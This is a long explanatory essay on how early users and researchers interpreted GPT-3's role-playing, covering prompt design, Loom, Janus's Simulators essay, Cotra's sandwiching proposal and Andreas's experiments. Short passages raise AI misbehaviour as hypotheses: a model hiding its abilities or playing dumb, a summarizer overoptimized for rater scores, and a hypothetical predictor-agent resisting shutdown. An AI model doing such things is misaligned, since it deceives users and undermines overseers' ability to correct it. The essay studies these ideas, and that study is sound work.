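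Robertson, who had needed persistence to get results, wrote in a comment on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* that people should pay less attention to spectacle and more to reproducibility. Harth took a step towards this by printing replies in sets of ten, which at least lets a reader count the bad ones.

### What people also saw outside the game

Many of the observations do not depend on AI Dungeon, because people with API access made them too.

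| Observation | On OpenAI's API | In AI Dungeon |
|---|---|---|
| A name, genre or heading brings out a whole manner of speaking | Gwern's parodies, lsusr's Yudkowsky | Sotala's captain, Turner's Hawking |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation too | Gwern's "Grandma" | Sotala's prince, Robertson's questions |
| The implied author affects the quality of the text | Sabeti's story headings | Turner's "smart" instance |
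| GPT-3 admits ignorance or rejects nonsense once an example shows how | Cammarata and Sabeti | oceaninthemiddleofanisland |
| GPT-3 has trouble with brackets | Mixed results on short strings | Breitman's John |
| Written steps improve arithmetic | Later experiments | Holo, Robertson's list |
| The model corrects a character's mistake in the player's name | No report | Turner and one of his readers |
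| Translations adapt to dialect and explain cultural references | No report | oceaninthemiddleofanisland |
| Count Grey and Kyros appear in unrelated stories | No report | Many players |

"No report" means only that none of the API users discussed so far described the behavior, and the last three rows aren't all evidence of the game's influence. Count Grey came from Latitude's stories, but the translations almost certainly didn't. oceaninthemiddleofanisland describes Dragon moving between registers of Indonesian and mixing in Sundanese for a construction worker talking to a close friend, which it is unlikely to have learned from English-language adventure stories. Players could therefore see abilities in the game that GPT-3 had acquired in its original training, even though a failure in the game was weak evidence about what GPT-3 could do elsewhere.

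Turner's "smart" instance is harder to attribute to either AI Dungeon or GPT-3. A warm-up could have helped Dragon by implying a cleverer speaker, which might have helped plain GPT-3 too, and by steering Dragon away from Latitude's stories. Someone would have had to try the same warm-up on both models to separate the two effects.

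## How was it explained in 2020 and 2021?

Turner's warm-up questions, Sabeti's story headings and Cammarata's "brilliant AI" all changed what GPT-3 wrote without changing its parameters. Several people gave the same explanation, that a predictor can continue a text well only if it infers what kind of text it is and who wrote it. The words "The patient should" might be followed by a dose in a medical textbook, a home remedy on a forum or a punchline in a comedy sketch. A program trained on all three can use only the prompt to tell which kind of text it is continuing.

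### Guessing the source

Call any kind of author or document that could have produced the prompt a source. The probability of a continuation is then a sum over all possible sources:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(continuation | source, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that this source wrote the prompt, and the second is the probability that this source would continue it this way. People in 2020 mostly explained the idea in words, but the formula makes the idea's consequences easier to see.

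Suppose a page of sums could come from only two authors, a careful one who gets 95% of the answers right and a careless one who gets 20% right. If the prompt makes the careful author 30% likely and the careless one 70% likely, the predictor writes a right answer with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 42.5%. If adding a textbook-style heading raises the probability of the careful author to 90%, the chance of a right answer becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%, though the predictor hasn't learned any new arithmetic.

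For the heading to raise the odds of a careful author from 3:7 to 9:1, careful authors must use such a heading 21 times as often as careless ones, by Bayes' rule. That seems possible for a formal exercise heading. A word like "brilliant" is probably a much weaker clue, because people also use it in jokes and bad stories.

The predictor's own answers become clues too, since they are part of the text that it continues. If the same author writes the whole page, the first answer affects the second like this:

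| Careful author at the start | First answer right | Second right, after a right answer | Second right, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | 70% | 22% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 93% | 47% |

This would explain why a few early mistakes by the pupil John could lead to many more, and why Turner's interviews went better after some sensible physics. It also fits OpenAI's finding that Codex wrote worse programs when its prompt contained buggy ones. But no heading can raise the score above 95%, because a prompt can only shift weight between sources. For GPT-3 the limit may be lower, since it can't imitate a careful author's answer to a sum it can't do.

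The formula is a rule of probability, so it is true of any predictor and any list of sources. It describes an ideal predictor and is not a finding about GPT-3's internals. The further claim that GPT-3 infers something about the whole document and then uses it to choose each token could turn out to be false.

Xie et al. (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed a formal version of this claim to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their theory, each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all of it, so a model must infer the concept to write coherent text. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, which the model can infer in the same way. Xie et al. proved that this can work even though a list of examples looks unlike the training documents. Their proof covers documents generated by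 a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose output depends on a state that isn't visible in the text.

They then trained small models on artificial text of this kind. The models picked up tasks from examples, and larger ones did so better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The order of the examples mattered, and sometimes a model did better with no examples than with a few. Large language models had already shown all of these behaviors, so the theory is at least a plausible explanation of them. But the artificial text was much simpler than the web, and a concept need not be an author or a character. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any hidden information that helps with the task as a concept, which is broad enough to fit almost any result. It also lists how models acquire concepts from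 real training text as a key challenge.

### Gwern's advice on prompts

Gwern's practical advice in the summer of 2020 was to work out what kind of text GPT-3 was treating the prompt as. Gwern suggested imagining that a stranger had emailed you the prompt with no explanation, and asking whether you would take it for a joke, a troll or spam. If a user asks how many eyes a horse has and GPT-3 starts a knock-knock joke, the user could rewrite the question to look less like the start of one.

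Irrelevant details in a prompt hurt because people usually mention things for a reason, even in fiction, so a predictor will continue as if those details mattered. The sniff in Marcus and Davis's story about grape juice may have had this effect. Typos hurt for a similar reason. Gwern later wrote that GPT-3 might infer that the author is "an idiot" and sensibly predict more idiotic text. Gwern didn't report comparing the same questions with and without typos, so this explained experience with the model rather than a measured effect.

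GPT-2 was worse than GPT-3 at keeping to a role. Given the start of a poem, it might write a few lines, end the document and begin a news article about Donald Trump. Gwern thought that poetry was so rare in its training text that GPT-2 kept switching to more common kinds of writing, and that it wasn't capable enough to infer what the prompt was for. In terms of the formula, GPT-2 put too little weight on the evidence in the prompt and too much on how common each source was. GPT-3 had a broader training set, in which news was less dominant, and Gwern suspected that it was also better at inferring intent. This may also be why a list of keywords helped to steer GPT-2 but seemed to help GPT-3 less or even harm it, since few people begin a document with such a list and it is therefore a poor clue to the source.

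Some of GPT-3's failures had other causes. It was bad at rhyme, which Gwern blamed on tokens because they hide the spelling and sound of words from the model. Adding commas to numbers improved its arithmetic, perhaps by making the tokens more regular. Gwern also noted that numbers with commas and dollar signs are common in financial documents, where the figures usually add up, so commas might have made GPT-3 more likely to continue as a source that gets its sums right. GPT-3 reliably got 34957 + 70764 wrong, but Gwern found that it answered correctly with commas, dollar signs and better sampling settings. Gwern changed these all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

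Gwern concluded that people should not blame the model until they had ruled out a bad prompt, a short context, awkward tokens and unlucky sampling. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which a child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail but can hardly pass by accident. This is a reasonable warning against trusting a single failure, but it could also excuse any number of them. Gwern's own test of parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, shows a way to avoid that problem. Gwern looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to 0 and 1 as well as its answers, and they stayed almost exactly equal however many examples the prompt contained. If GPT-3 had been able to do the task at all, more examples should have changed those probabilities.

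### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Brown and colleagues had called language models "few-shot learners" because GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples often teach GPT-3 nothing. A handful of translated sentences is too little to teach French and can only show that the text is a list of translations, which GPT-3 can already continue. Reynolds and McDonell called this "task location". If they were right, a prompt that identified the task clearly enough shouldn't need examples.

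They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of OpenAI's smaller models, Babbage and Curie. Their "simple colon" prompt had "French:" and the French phrase on one line, then "English:" on the next. Another prompt introduced a character: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

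| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, OpenAI's own results | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, Reynolds and McDonell's results | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

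On Curie, the simple colon prompt without examples scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Gwern found this surprising. On Babbage, however, the same prompt scored 1.6 points lower than OpenAI's format with ten examples. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scores. With one example they got 24.1 on Curie, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for what Reynolds and McDonell assumed was the same model. They suggested that OpenAI had changed its service or used settings they didn't know about. None of their prompts matched OpenAI's results with 64 examples, and limits on the service kept them from testing that many. The experiment therefore shows that a better format can replace several examples, though examples may still help.

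The masterful translator prompt, a direct test of using a character, made little difference. It scored three points higher than the simple colon prompt on Babbage and 0.4 points lower on Curie. Both prompts make it clear that English comes next, and praising the translator hardly helped beyond that.

Adding one example to the simple colon prompt lowered its score by between five and six points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell found in the output that the models were treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one story, so material from the example appeared in the translation of the new sentence. Two consecutive sentences often do belong to the same story, but ten unrelated sentences are much harder to read that way, and with ten examples the score recovered.

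The low scores without examples also included different kinds of failure. With OpenAI's format, the models often didn't attempt a translation, but wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that excluding these cases would bring the scores with no examples and with 64 much closer together. Checking this would have been a good test of their theory, because it would separate failing to identify the task from failing to do it, but they analysed only the overall scores.

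Gwern instead described the same ability as "meta-learning". On this account, GPT-3 met so many kinds of text in training that it had to learn how to adapt to a new one as it read, and the numbers it computes while reading a prompt form a sort of temporary model fitted to that prompt. Translation can't settle which account is better, since GPT-3 had certainly seen French before, so an invented task is more useful. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who expanded the second half of Reynolds and McDonell's paper into an essay, gave the example of "Roish", which is English with "ro" added to the end of each word. GPT-3 can't simply have remembered a newly invented language, though it may have known similar word games. Janus also rejected a conclusion some readers had drawn from the paper, that prompts without examples are always better.

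### A character as shorthand

If a prompt is meant to identify a source, naming a character is a quick way to do it. Reynolds and McDonell suggested putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand or Eliezer Yudkowsky instead of describing the kind of answer you want. Each name implies opinions, a style and assumptions about the question that might take paragraphs to spell out. Reynolds and McDonell called this "memetic proxy", meaning that a figure from shared culture stands in for a set of instructions.

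A familiar scene can also guide how GPT-3 behaves. Reynolds and McDonell warned that if you just ask GPT-3 to explain things simply and correct you when you are wrong, you may get a comic dialogue in which it always says you are wrong and becomes more and more exasperated. They thought a conversation between a teacher and a student would work better, because people already expect teachers to be patient and thorough, but they didn't compare the two prompts. Breitman had used a teacher and a student in his game with John. A student who keeps making mistakes fits that scene as well as a patient teacher does, so the choice of which character GPT-3 plays matters as much as the choice of scene.

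Reynolds and McDonell also warned against treating GPT-3 as a single person. Its probabilities cover the ways "any person" might continue a prompt, so continuations of an ambiguous prompt can contradict one another as if different people had written them. For example, if a prompt asks for a translation from French into English and then gives a French sentence, the text could well continue in French, since people translate whole passages. Adding a new line after the sentence makes English more likely, as does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". Putting the sentence in quotation marks also helps, although a longer French passage might itself contain quotations. The "English:" in the simple colon prompt leaves the least room for other continuations. They wrote that a good prompt should fit the text you want and be inconsistent with the text you don't want.

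This explains why adding a character to a prompt sometimes failed. The name "Albert Einstein" fits a text in which a careful physicist speaks, but it also fits a comedy in which Einstein points to his hair. A user who thinks only of the physicist won't notice that the prompt also allows the comedy.

### Prompts that write prompts

Writing a separate prompt for every problem takes time, so Reynolds and McDonell tried having GPT-3 do part of this work. After a question, they added a general phrase such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and let the model write out a procedure before it answered. They called such a phrase a "metaprompt". Kojima and colleagues tested a similar opening on hundreds of problems a year later, but Reynolds and McDonell showed only a few examples, all from the largest GPT-3 at temperature zero.

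In one prompt, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. It correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, but then gave the final answer as 27 instead of 81. The paper printed this without noting the mistake. The steps were fluent enough to mislead people studying the model's reasoning. Janus later admitted having thought that 27 was right, and nobody pointed out the error for months.

In another problem, GPT-3 had to choose the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The right choice was "fledgling" and "experience", since a braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience. In the longer run that Janus published, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan, followed it and chose "invalid" and "malady". Janus thought repetition had ruined the answer. GPT-3 kept noting that each pair consisted of two nouns instead of comparing the pairs. A different metaprompt led to the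 right choice, but Janus suspected it worked only because the right answer came first in the list.

The most elaborate metaprompt was a short science-fiction story about an "Expert Generator". The narrator types a question into a machine, which finds the person most qualified to answer it, alive or dead, real or fictional, and simulates them. GPT-3 filled in what the expert needed to know, then the expert's name, and then the answer. The story combined the two ideas by having GPT-3 choose the character that would stand in for the instructions.

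| Question | Expert that GPT-3 chose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | Carl Sagan | A mostly correct account of how air scatters blue light |
| How can people make sure that advanced AI does what they want? | Elon Musk | People should upload their minds and merge with it |
| What is f(f(3))? | John von Neumann | He "stared at me silently", again and again |

When Musk's name came up, GPT-3 had the narrator say that he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. A reader might expect to see Musk in such a story, but that doesn't make him the best person to ask. Von Neumann was an excellent choice for mathematics, but he appeared as a mysterious hologram, and silence suited that character better than doing a sum. GPT-3's frequent repetition may also have caused the silence, because after a character has stared silently twice, a third time becomes the likely continuation.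 Because GPT-3 was continuing a story, it predicted what would happen next, and the right answer was only one of the possibilities.

Reynolds and McDonell noticed that GPT-3 was much better at spotting errors in a passage than at writing one without errors, though they gave no figures. This fits the conversation in which GPT-3 had "Turner" object to an exploding bullet it had just written about. Reynolds and McDonell proposed taking advantage of this difference by using models to judge open-ended answers.

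### One prompt, many continuations

If a prompt has many possible sources, a single reply gives a poor idea of what the model predicts. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) proposed thinking of a language model as a "multiverse generator", which produces a tree of possible stories instead of a single story. The tree branches at every token, and each reply follows one path through it.

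They distinguished between uncertainty about the present and uncertainty about the future. When Captain Gruz first grinned at the prince in Sotala's game, the text left unclear whether he was an ally or a traitor, which is uncertainty about the present. Even if he was a traitor, he might have attacked at once or waited, which is uncertainty about the future. These correspond roughly to the two factors in the formula, the weight on each source and what that source would write next. Re-rolling a reply can change either one, so a player who gets a completely different captain on the second try may only have gotten a different interpretation of the same prompt.

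Janus developed the idea in a 2021 essay. According to *link to language models are multiverse generators*, a short recommendation of the essay on LessWrong, Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch. *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, a later introduction to Janus's writing, describes the model's output as a weighted mixture of many processes that could have produced the text, which is the same formula with the processes as the sources.

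The idea also led to a writing tool called Loom, which generates several continuations of a passage and lets the writer follow more than one. Unlike a finished AI Dungeon story, Loom keeps the alternatives visible, arranged as a tree. Reynolds and McDonell tested the tool with only five people, too few to tell whether it improved anyone's writing.

One reader of Janus's essay found the comparison with physics natural but wondered how much it explained. The reader noted that a chess program also considers a branching tree of possible games, and that nearly the same essay could be written about it, though it would seem less beautiful. The reader suspected that the idea appealed mainly because people are good at finding meaning in text. This is a fair objection to the physics. The useful part of the essay is its practical advice to look at a set of replies rather than just one, which Harth had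 done without mentioning universes.

Janus also noticed that long passages tended to get worse unless a person corrected them, because nonsense in the text did more harm than a brilliant sentence did good. The earlier example shows the same imbalance for single answers. Under the textbook heading, one wrong answer lowers the chance that the next is right from 87.5% to 47%, while a right answer raises it only to 93%. But wrong answers are rare under that heading, so the average for the second answer is still 87.5%. An ideal predictor's answers would therefore get worse on some pages but not on average.

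The decline Janus saw therefore needs another cause, most likely that GPT-3 was not an ideal predictor. It made mistakes that a careful author would not have made, then continued the text as if the author had made them. Gwern explained its endless loops similarly. As more of the text came from GPT-3 itself, the text became less like anything people write, and GPT-3 had never learned to recover from that.

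### An imitator isn't trying to help

By 2021 Gwern was saying that GPT-3 role-played as accurately as it could, with "nothing under the mask beyond raw intelligence". If so, the model would play a bad doctor as readily as a good one. Some alignment researchers saw this as a small, existing case of the problem they worried about in more powerful systems.

Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning GPT-3. In an October 2020 post advertising jobs there, he wrote that OpenAI would be much better off with a model that tried to help its users than with one that tried to guess how a web page continues. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about the risks of AI, he defined an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". GPT-3 fell short of that standard even when it worked perfectly, because it was trained to write a likely answer to a question even when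 the user wanted a true one.

Christiano thought GPT-3 was similar enough to the advanced AI he expected that his team could work on the real problem, not a warm-up exercise, without relying on speculative analogies. The team had already trained models using people's judgments of their output. It now spent most of its effort on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising more text than a person has time to read. Smaller models would handle short passages and help people oversee a larger model.

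When a reader asked how such a model could be dangerous, Christiano answered that people could describe a situation and a desired result to a more powerful version, and ask what action would bring that result about. He expected many people to use such systems, and feared that the systems would become better than humans at steering events without any of them trying to help people get what they wanted. The reader then asked what alignment could mean for GPT-3, which isn't really an agent. This is a good question because a character in the model's text can have aims, while the model itself may have none beyond prediction, if that counts as an aim.

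In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy turned the problem into a research proposal. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) used medical advice as its main example. Cotra argued that GPT-3 had taken in so much about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but that it seemed to "want" to play "a strange improv game", pretending to be a random internet user. The quotation marks around "want" are Cotra's, and the formula explains the same behavior without assuming that GPT-3 wants anything. A casual question about an illness looks like a forum post, so the likely reply is one from a forum.

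Cotra asked how people could get GPT-3 to give the best advice it could, and how they would recognize that advice if they knew less than the model did. A better prompt might make GPT-3 write like a doctor instead of a forum user, but an ideal predictor would then write what a doctor would, including the mistakes. She was more interested in training than in prompting. OpenAI researchers had already trained a model on people's ratings of summaries of Reddit posts, and its summaries became better than the posters' own. But when the researchers optimized it too hard for high scores, its summaries became strange and repetitive.

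To go further, she proposed "sandwiching". Researchers would pick a task where the model was better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for ways to help the less skilled group train it as well as the experts could. For instance, people who can't program might try to train a model to write code, using other models to explain what the code does. The experts would take no part in the training but would judge whether it had worked.

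The proposal assumes that GPT-3 has good advice to give. In a comment on *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader reasoned that GPT-3 would then know more than the average person about nearly everything and would hide an unknown part of its intelligence because "it just wants to mimic humans". The reader also described the opposite case, in which GPT-3 has absorbed many possible statements about medicine but has no way to separate the true ones from the nonsense. No prompt could then bring out the good advice, and people would have to supply the truth themselves. The reader guessed that the reality was somewhere in between. Cotra offered only "suggestive" evidence from certain prompts, so her example gave a reason to investigate but did not measure what GPT-3 knew.

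Other readers disagreed about how hard the problem was. One thought it might be too easy, since someone could fine-tune GPT-3 on expert medical advice. Another suggested tagging passages in the training text by what they did well, such as giving correct medical advice, so that users could later ask for that kind of text by its tag. The tag would give the model a very strong clue to the text's source, provided that someone could reliably tell which advice was correct.

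That condition worried a third reader, who expected training on human ratings to produce answers that looked good to the raters. The reader compared Cotra's plan to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't tell whether the contract provides it. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Cotra agreed that it was a major danger but hoped that attempts at sandwiching would lead to better methods.

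## How much of the later view of models as simulators was already there?

Christiano and Cotra wanted models that do more than imitate, while Janus was more interested in what an imitator is. Janus wrote a long essay on this question, *Simulators*, and posted it in September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. *Simulators* calls a model trained only to predict text a "simulator", and anything that appears in its text, such as a person or a ship's computer, a "simulacrum" (plural "simulacra"). The essay is still influential in discussions of base models. Gwern had already used "simulacrum" in June 2020, calling GPT-3's imitation of a Gwern essay "an uncanny simulacrum of myself". Much of the thinking behind *Simulators* also goes back to that summer.

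### From AI Dungeon to Loom

Before GPT-3, Janus was an amateur optics researcher who studied how light waves interfere. In the summer of 2020 an old school friend introduced Janus to the model. According to a former housemate, Janus then spent hundreds of hours with it, first in AI Dungeon and later through OpenAI's API.

A limitation of the game led to Loom, the branching writing tool, as Janus explained in a post quoted in *Multiverse Writing*. Janus liked the game's pinned memory and automatic summaries but complained that its adventures were "single-history", meaning that the game saved only one version of each. Players could get around this by copying the whole adventure before starting a new branch, but the game didn't record that two copies had split from the same point, so a player with more than a few branches soon lost track. Loom shows the branches as a tree. Janus used it for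 all writing with GPT-3 and for trying out prompts.

Gwern had noticed the same hidden tree of replies. To make the game cheaper and better, Gwern's *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* (2021) proposed saving the model's replies and sharing them among all players, who would mostly read stored text and vote for the best branches. The proposal was not meant to explain GPT-3, but a tree of replies also changes how readers see a character. Captain Gruz, the only captain in a finished adventure, might be one of ten in a tree, all following from the same sentence and some of them honest. That makes it harder to believe that any of them speaks for the model.

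Janus wrote in *Simulators* that the name was never a deliberate choice, and that after "hours of GPT gameplay" it seemed obvious that playing with GPT meant running simulations. "Gameplay" here may mean any use of GPT-3 for play, since the passage doesn't mention AI Dungeon. Most of Janus's experience was with open-ended texts that ran to hundreds of pages, which Brown and colleagues did not cover in their tests of single answers. The link from AI Dungeon to Loom is well documented, but the evidence that the game led to the idea of simulators is what Janus and a housemate said later.

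### Characters who noticed the machine

Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022) describes some of Janus's GPT-3 stories, in which characters come to suspect that a machine is writing them. According to Janus, this happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake, such as having a character in a Victorian story take out a cell phone. GPT-3 then had to continue the story with the phone in it. A human author who puts a phone in Victorian London is probably writing about a dream or a simulation, so a likely next line has someone remark on how strange the phone is. Once the characters are discussing whether their world is real, the text has become a story about a dream or a simulation.

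The most elaborate example imitates a chapter of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. In it, Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about magical books that contain endless possible stories, and about spirits who exist only on a book's pages, where they argue and compete. A slide in his lecture then starts to type itself, and Harry guesses that the page is creating a universe as he reads it.

This is a good description of a text generator, but Alexander calls it a "rigged demo". Janus had used Loom to choose between continuations, picked a favorite from a long period of this work, and let Alexander quote the best parts. Fifty choices among four equally likely continuations would add 100 bits of selection, by the measure one of lsusr's readers proposed. With that much steering, a writer could find almost anything they wanted in GPT-3.

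GPT-3's output after it accidentally fell into a loop is better evidence. It sometimes repeated the same words over and over, then generated a statement that this was an example of text from a transformer language model. When Janus tried to generate documentation for Loom, one continuation became line after line of "and", followed by a statement that the essay discussed how to use GPT-2. Endless loops were a well-known fault of GPT-2, and many of the web pages that contained them were about that model. GPT-3 had therefore continued the text as the kind of page most likely to contain such a loop. The text named GPT-2 instead of GPT-3, as one would expect if the model was predicting a web page and had no special access to facts about itself.

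### A law and the things that obey it

In the main argument of *Simulators*, Janus compares GPT-3's token-by-token writing to physics. The text is like the present state of the world, and the model is like the law that determines what can happen next. On this analogy, the model can write a character who wants something without wanting it itself, just as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their desires.

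Janus applies this to tests. A wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character or document in that prompt, and a different prompt may do better. Similarly, we don't attribute a student's failed exam to the laws of physics, even though they governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student under the same laws may pass.

The comparison is imperfect, and Janus warns against applying it too simply. A real student's knowledge is in their brain, which is part of the state of the world, but a character described in three sentences has no brain in the prompt. Whatever Turner's Hawking could say about bullets had to come from the interview so far or from GPT-3's parameters. A character can therefore be less capable than the model, but not much more capable unless the prompt supplies information or writing out steps allows extra calculation.

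The essay's discussion of goals goes furthest beyond the observations of 2020. Philosophers of AI had long argued that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, which they called the orthogonality thesis. Janus adds a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents pursuing any goals, with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. Such a model can write two enemies in the same scene and then an accident that ruins both their plans. It may write a villain destroyed by his own arrogance just because villains in stories often end that way.

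Janus thought it invited bad predictions to describe the model itself as an agent whose goal is to predict well. Such an agent would have reasons to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. Gwern had given a similar description on a chat server, saying that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles.

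GPT-3's training did not reward any of that. For each token in an existing document, training adjusted the parameters to make that token more probable. The model's predictions never entered the document, so the model could not improve its score by writing dull, repetitive sentences that would be easy to continue.

Alex Turner, who had interviewed Hawking, pointed out in a comment that training looks beyond the next token, because it also adjusts the calculations at earlier positions to help with later ones. Janus had acknowledged this in a footnote. A model may therefore prepare for later words, but training still does not reward it for changing them, since they are fixed too.

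The argument also requires that training to predict produces a system that only predicts. Janus states this condition and lists several ways it could fail. For instance, many rules might fit the training text equally well but produce different outputs for prompts unlike anything in it.

### What researchers made of the idea

Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made a similar argument without citing Janus. Documents on the web contradict one another, but each usually comes from someone whose beliefs and aims are consistent for at least a page. A model that predicts the rest of a page should therefore infer what its author believes and wants.

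Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write more. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an author who believed A, 33% with one who believed B, and 36% only with one who believed everything. That is close to the equal mix in the training articles.

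A simple formula could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token. That is close to the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two sets are the same size with no overlap. An author who believes everything will then draw all five statements from one set one time in 16, and so look like an A or B author. These authors wrote a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time (1/3 × 1/16).

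Andreas then started the network in the average internal state for A articles, and 89% of what it wrote fitted an A author, so the information about the author was affecting the text. The source-inference explanation of 2020 had assumed the same effect in GPT-3, and Andreas showed it in a network small enough to check.

Real models are messier, but Andreas cites a 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues on descriptions of laboratory work and text adventures. They found that a model's internal numbers recorded facts such as whether a beaker was empty. When they changed the numbers to represent a full beaker as empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. A model can thus keep track of things in a story even when the game's program has no record of them, as with the library guard.

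Another example is relevant to the pupil John. Andreas gave a later version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and the narrator explained why this was wrong. This is stronger evidence than Holo's "19" followed by "20", because the model got the physics right when Pat was a physicist. But these are only two samples about a famous demonstration, from a model trained to follow instructions.

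Andreas also reads the *TruthfulQA* results as evidence that GPT-3 could infer an honest author, though part of its gain from the better prompt came from answering less often. The models also often failed to keep an author coherent. In one sample, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says their mother always made it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the idea to a wider academic audience in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Their paper isn't independent support for Janus, because Reynolds and McDonell had written the 2021 papers on prompts and multiverses, and the paper cites *Simulators* for its main terms. They compare a model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance.

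"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays it picks an object at the start. A model that writes only its answers doesn't need to pick one, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. Suppose three objects still fit, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two reveals will then disagree 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²). Someone who had chosen an object at the start and answered honestly would name the same one every time. A character's past or secret motive may be just as unsettled until the model writes it down.

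Shanahan and colleagues also use re-rolling to distinguish three kinds of false answer. If a model is making something up, its answers should vary a lot between re-rolls. If it learned a wrong or outdated fact in training, it should give much the same answer each time. A model playing a liar may also be consistent, but it should say different things to people who know different things. Their example is a crooked car dealer who lies about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the car's age, and about the age to a buyer who knows only the mileage. AI Dungeon players could already re-roll answers in 2020, so they could have checked for made-up ones this way, but they mostly re-rolled to get rid of bad answers.

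### What people had already written

Several parts of the theory appear in writing from 2020 and 2021. The table covers only the people and works discussed so far, plus the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Janus quotes.

| Idea | In 2020 or 2021 | In *Simulators* |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt picks the character | Cammarata, Gwern, Turner | Yes |
| A character's mistakes may not be the model's limit | Readers of the game with John | Yes, with the exam comparison |
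| The model is not any one of its characters | Chalmers, Reynolds and McDonell | Yes |
| Text unfolds under a rule, as events do under physics | In outline, by Reynolds and McDonell and Janus | Worked out at length |
| A character's goals are not the model's | In outline, by Chalmers | A general thesis |
| Training to predict gives no reason to steer events | No | Yes |
| Further training changes the characters | Only for Latitude's adventure stories | Briefly |

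Descriptions from the time are often close to the later view. Cammarata had said that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right, and Chalmers wrote shortly after its release that it was like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He suggested that questions about agency and consciousness might apply to the systems GPT-3 drives rather than to GPT-3 itself. This is nearly the later distinction between simulator and simulacrum.

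Reynolds and McDonell came closest to the full theory in February 2021. They wrote that predicting how GPT-3 will react to a prompt means modelling "virtual human writer(s)", but that GPT-3 resembles "a superposition of authors" rather than one person. They thought an exact theory of prompts would be about as hard to write down as the Hamiltonian of observable reality, the function from which physicists could derive how everything changes. They also wrote that most prompting techniques had spread through blogs and social media among users of the API and AI Dungeon, and they named Gwern, Sabeti, Robertson and kleptid. Their paper therefore documents a link between the players and academic work. Reynolds and McDonell later helped Shanahan turn Janus's essay into an academic paper too.

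Quoting only the remarks that fit the theory would make it look more common in 2020 than it was. Others read the same transcripts and wrote as if GPT-3 were a single mind that was hiding something. Yudkowsky suspected it of playing dumb, and a reader of Turner's interviews thought it was holding back what it knew. Lacker asked GPT-3 whether it had understood his nonsense questions, which makes little sense if the answer comes from a character.

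Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented on *Simulators* that its claims had been mostly obvious to people who used the models. He wasn't surprised that they seemed new to readers immersed in theories of goal-seeking machines. His comment came well after the essay, so hindsight may have influenced it, but it matches what several LessWrong readers said about John's mistakes at the time.

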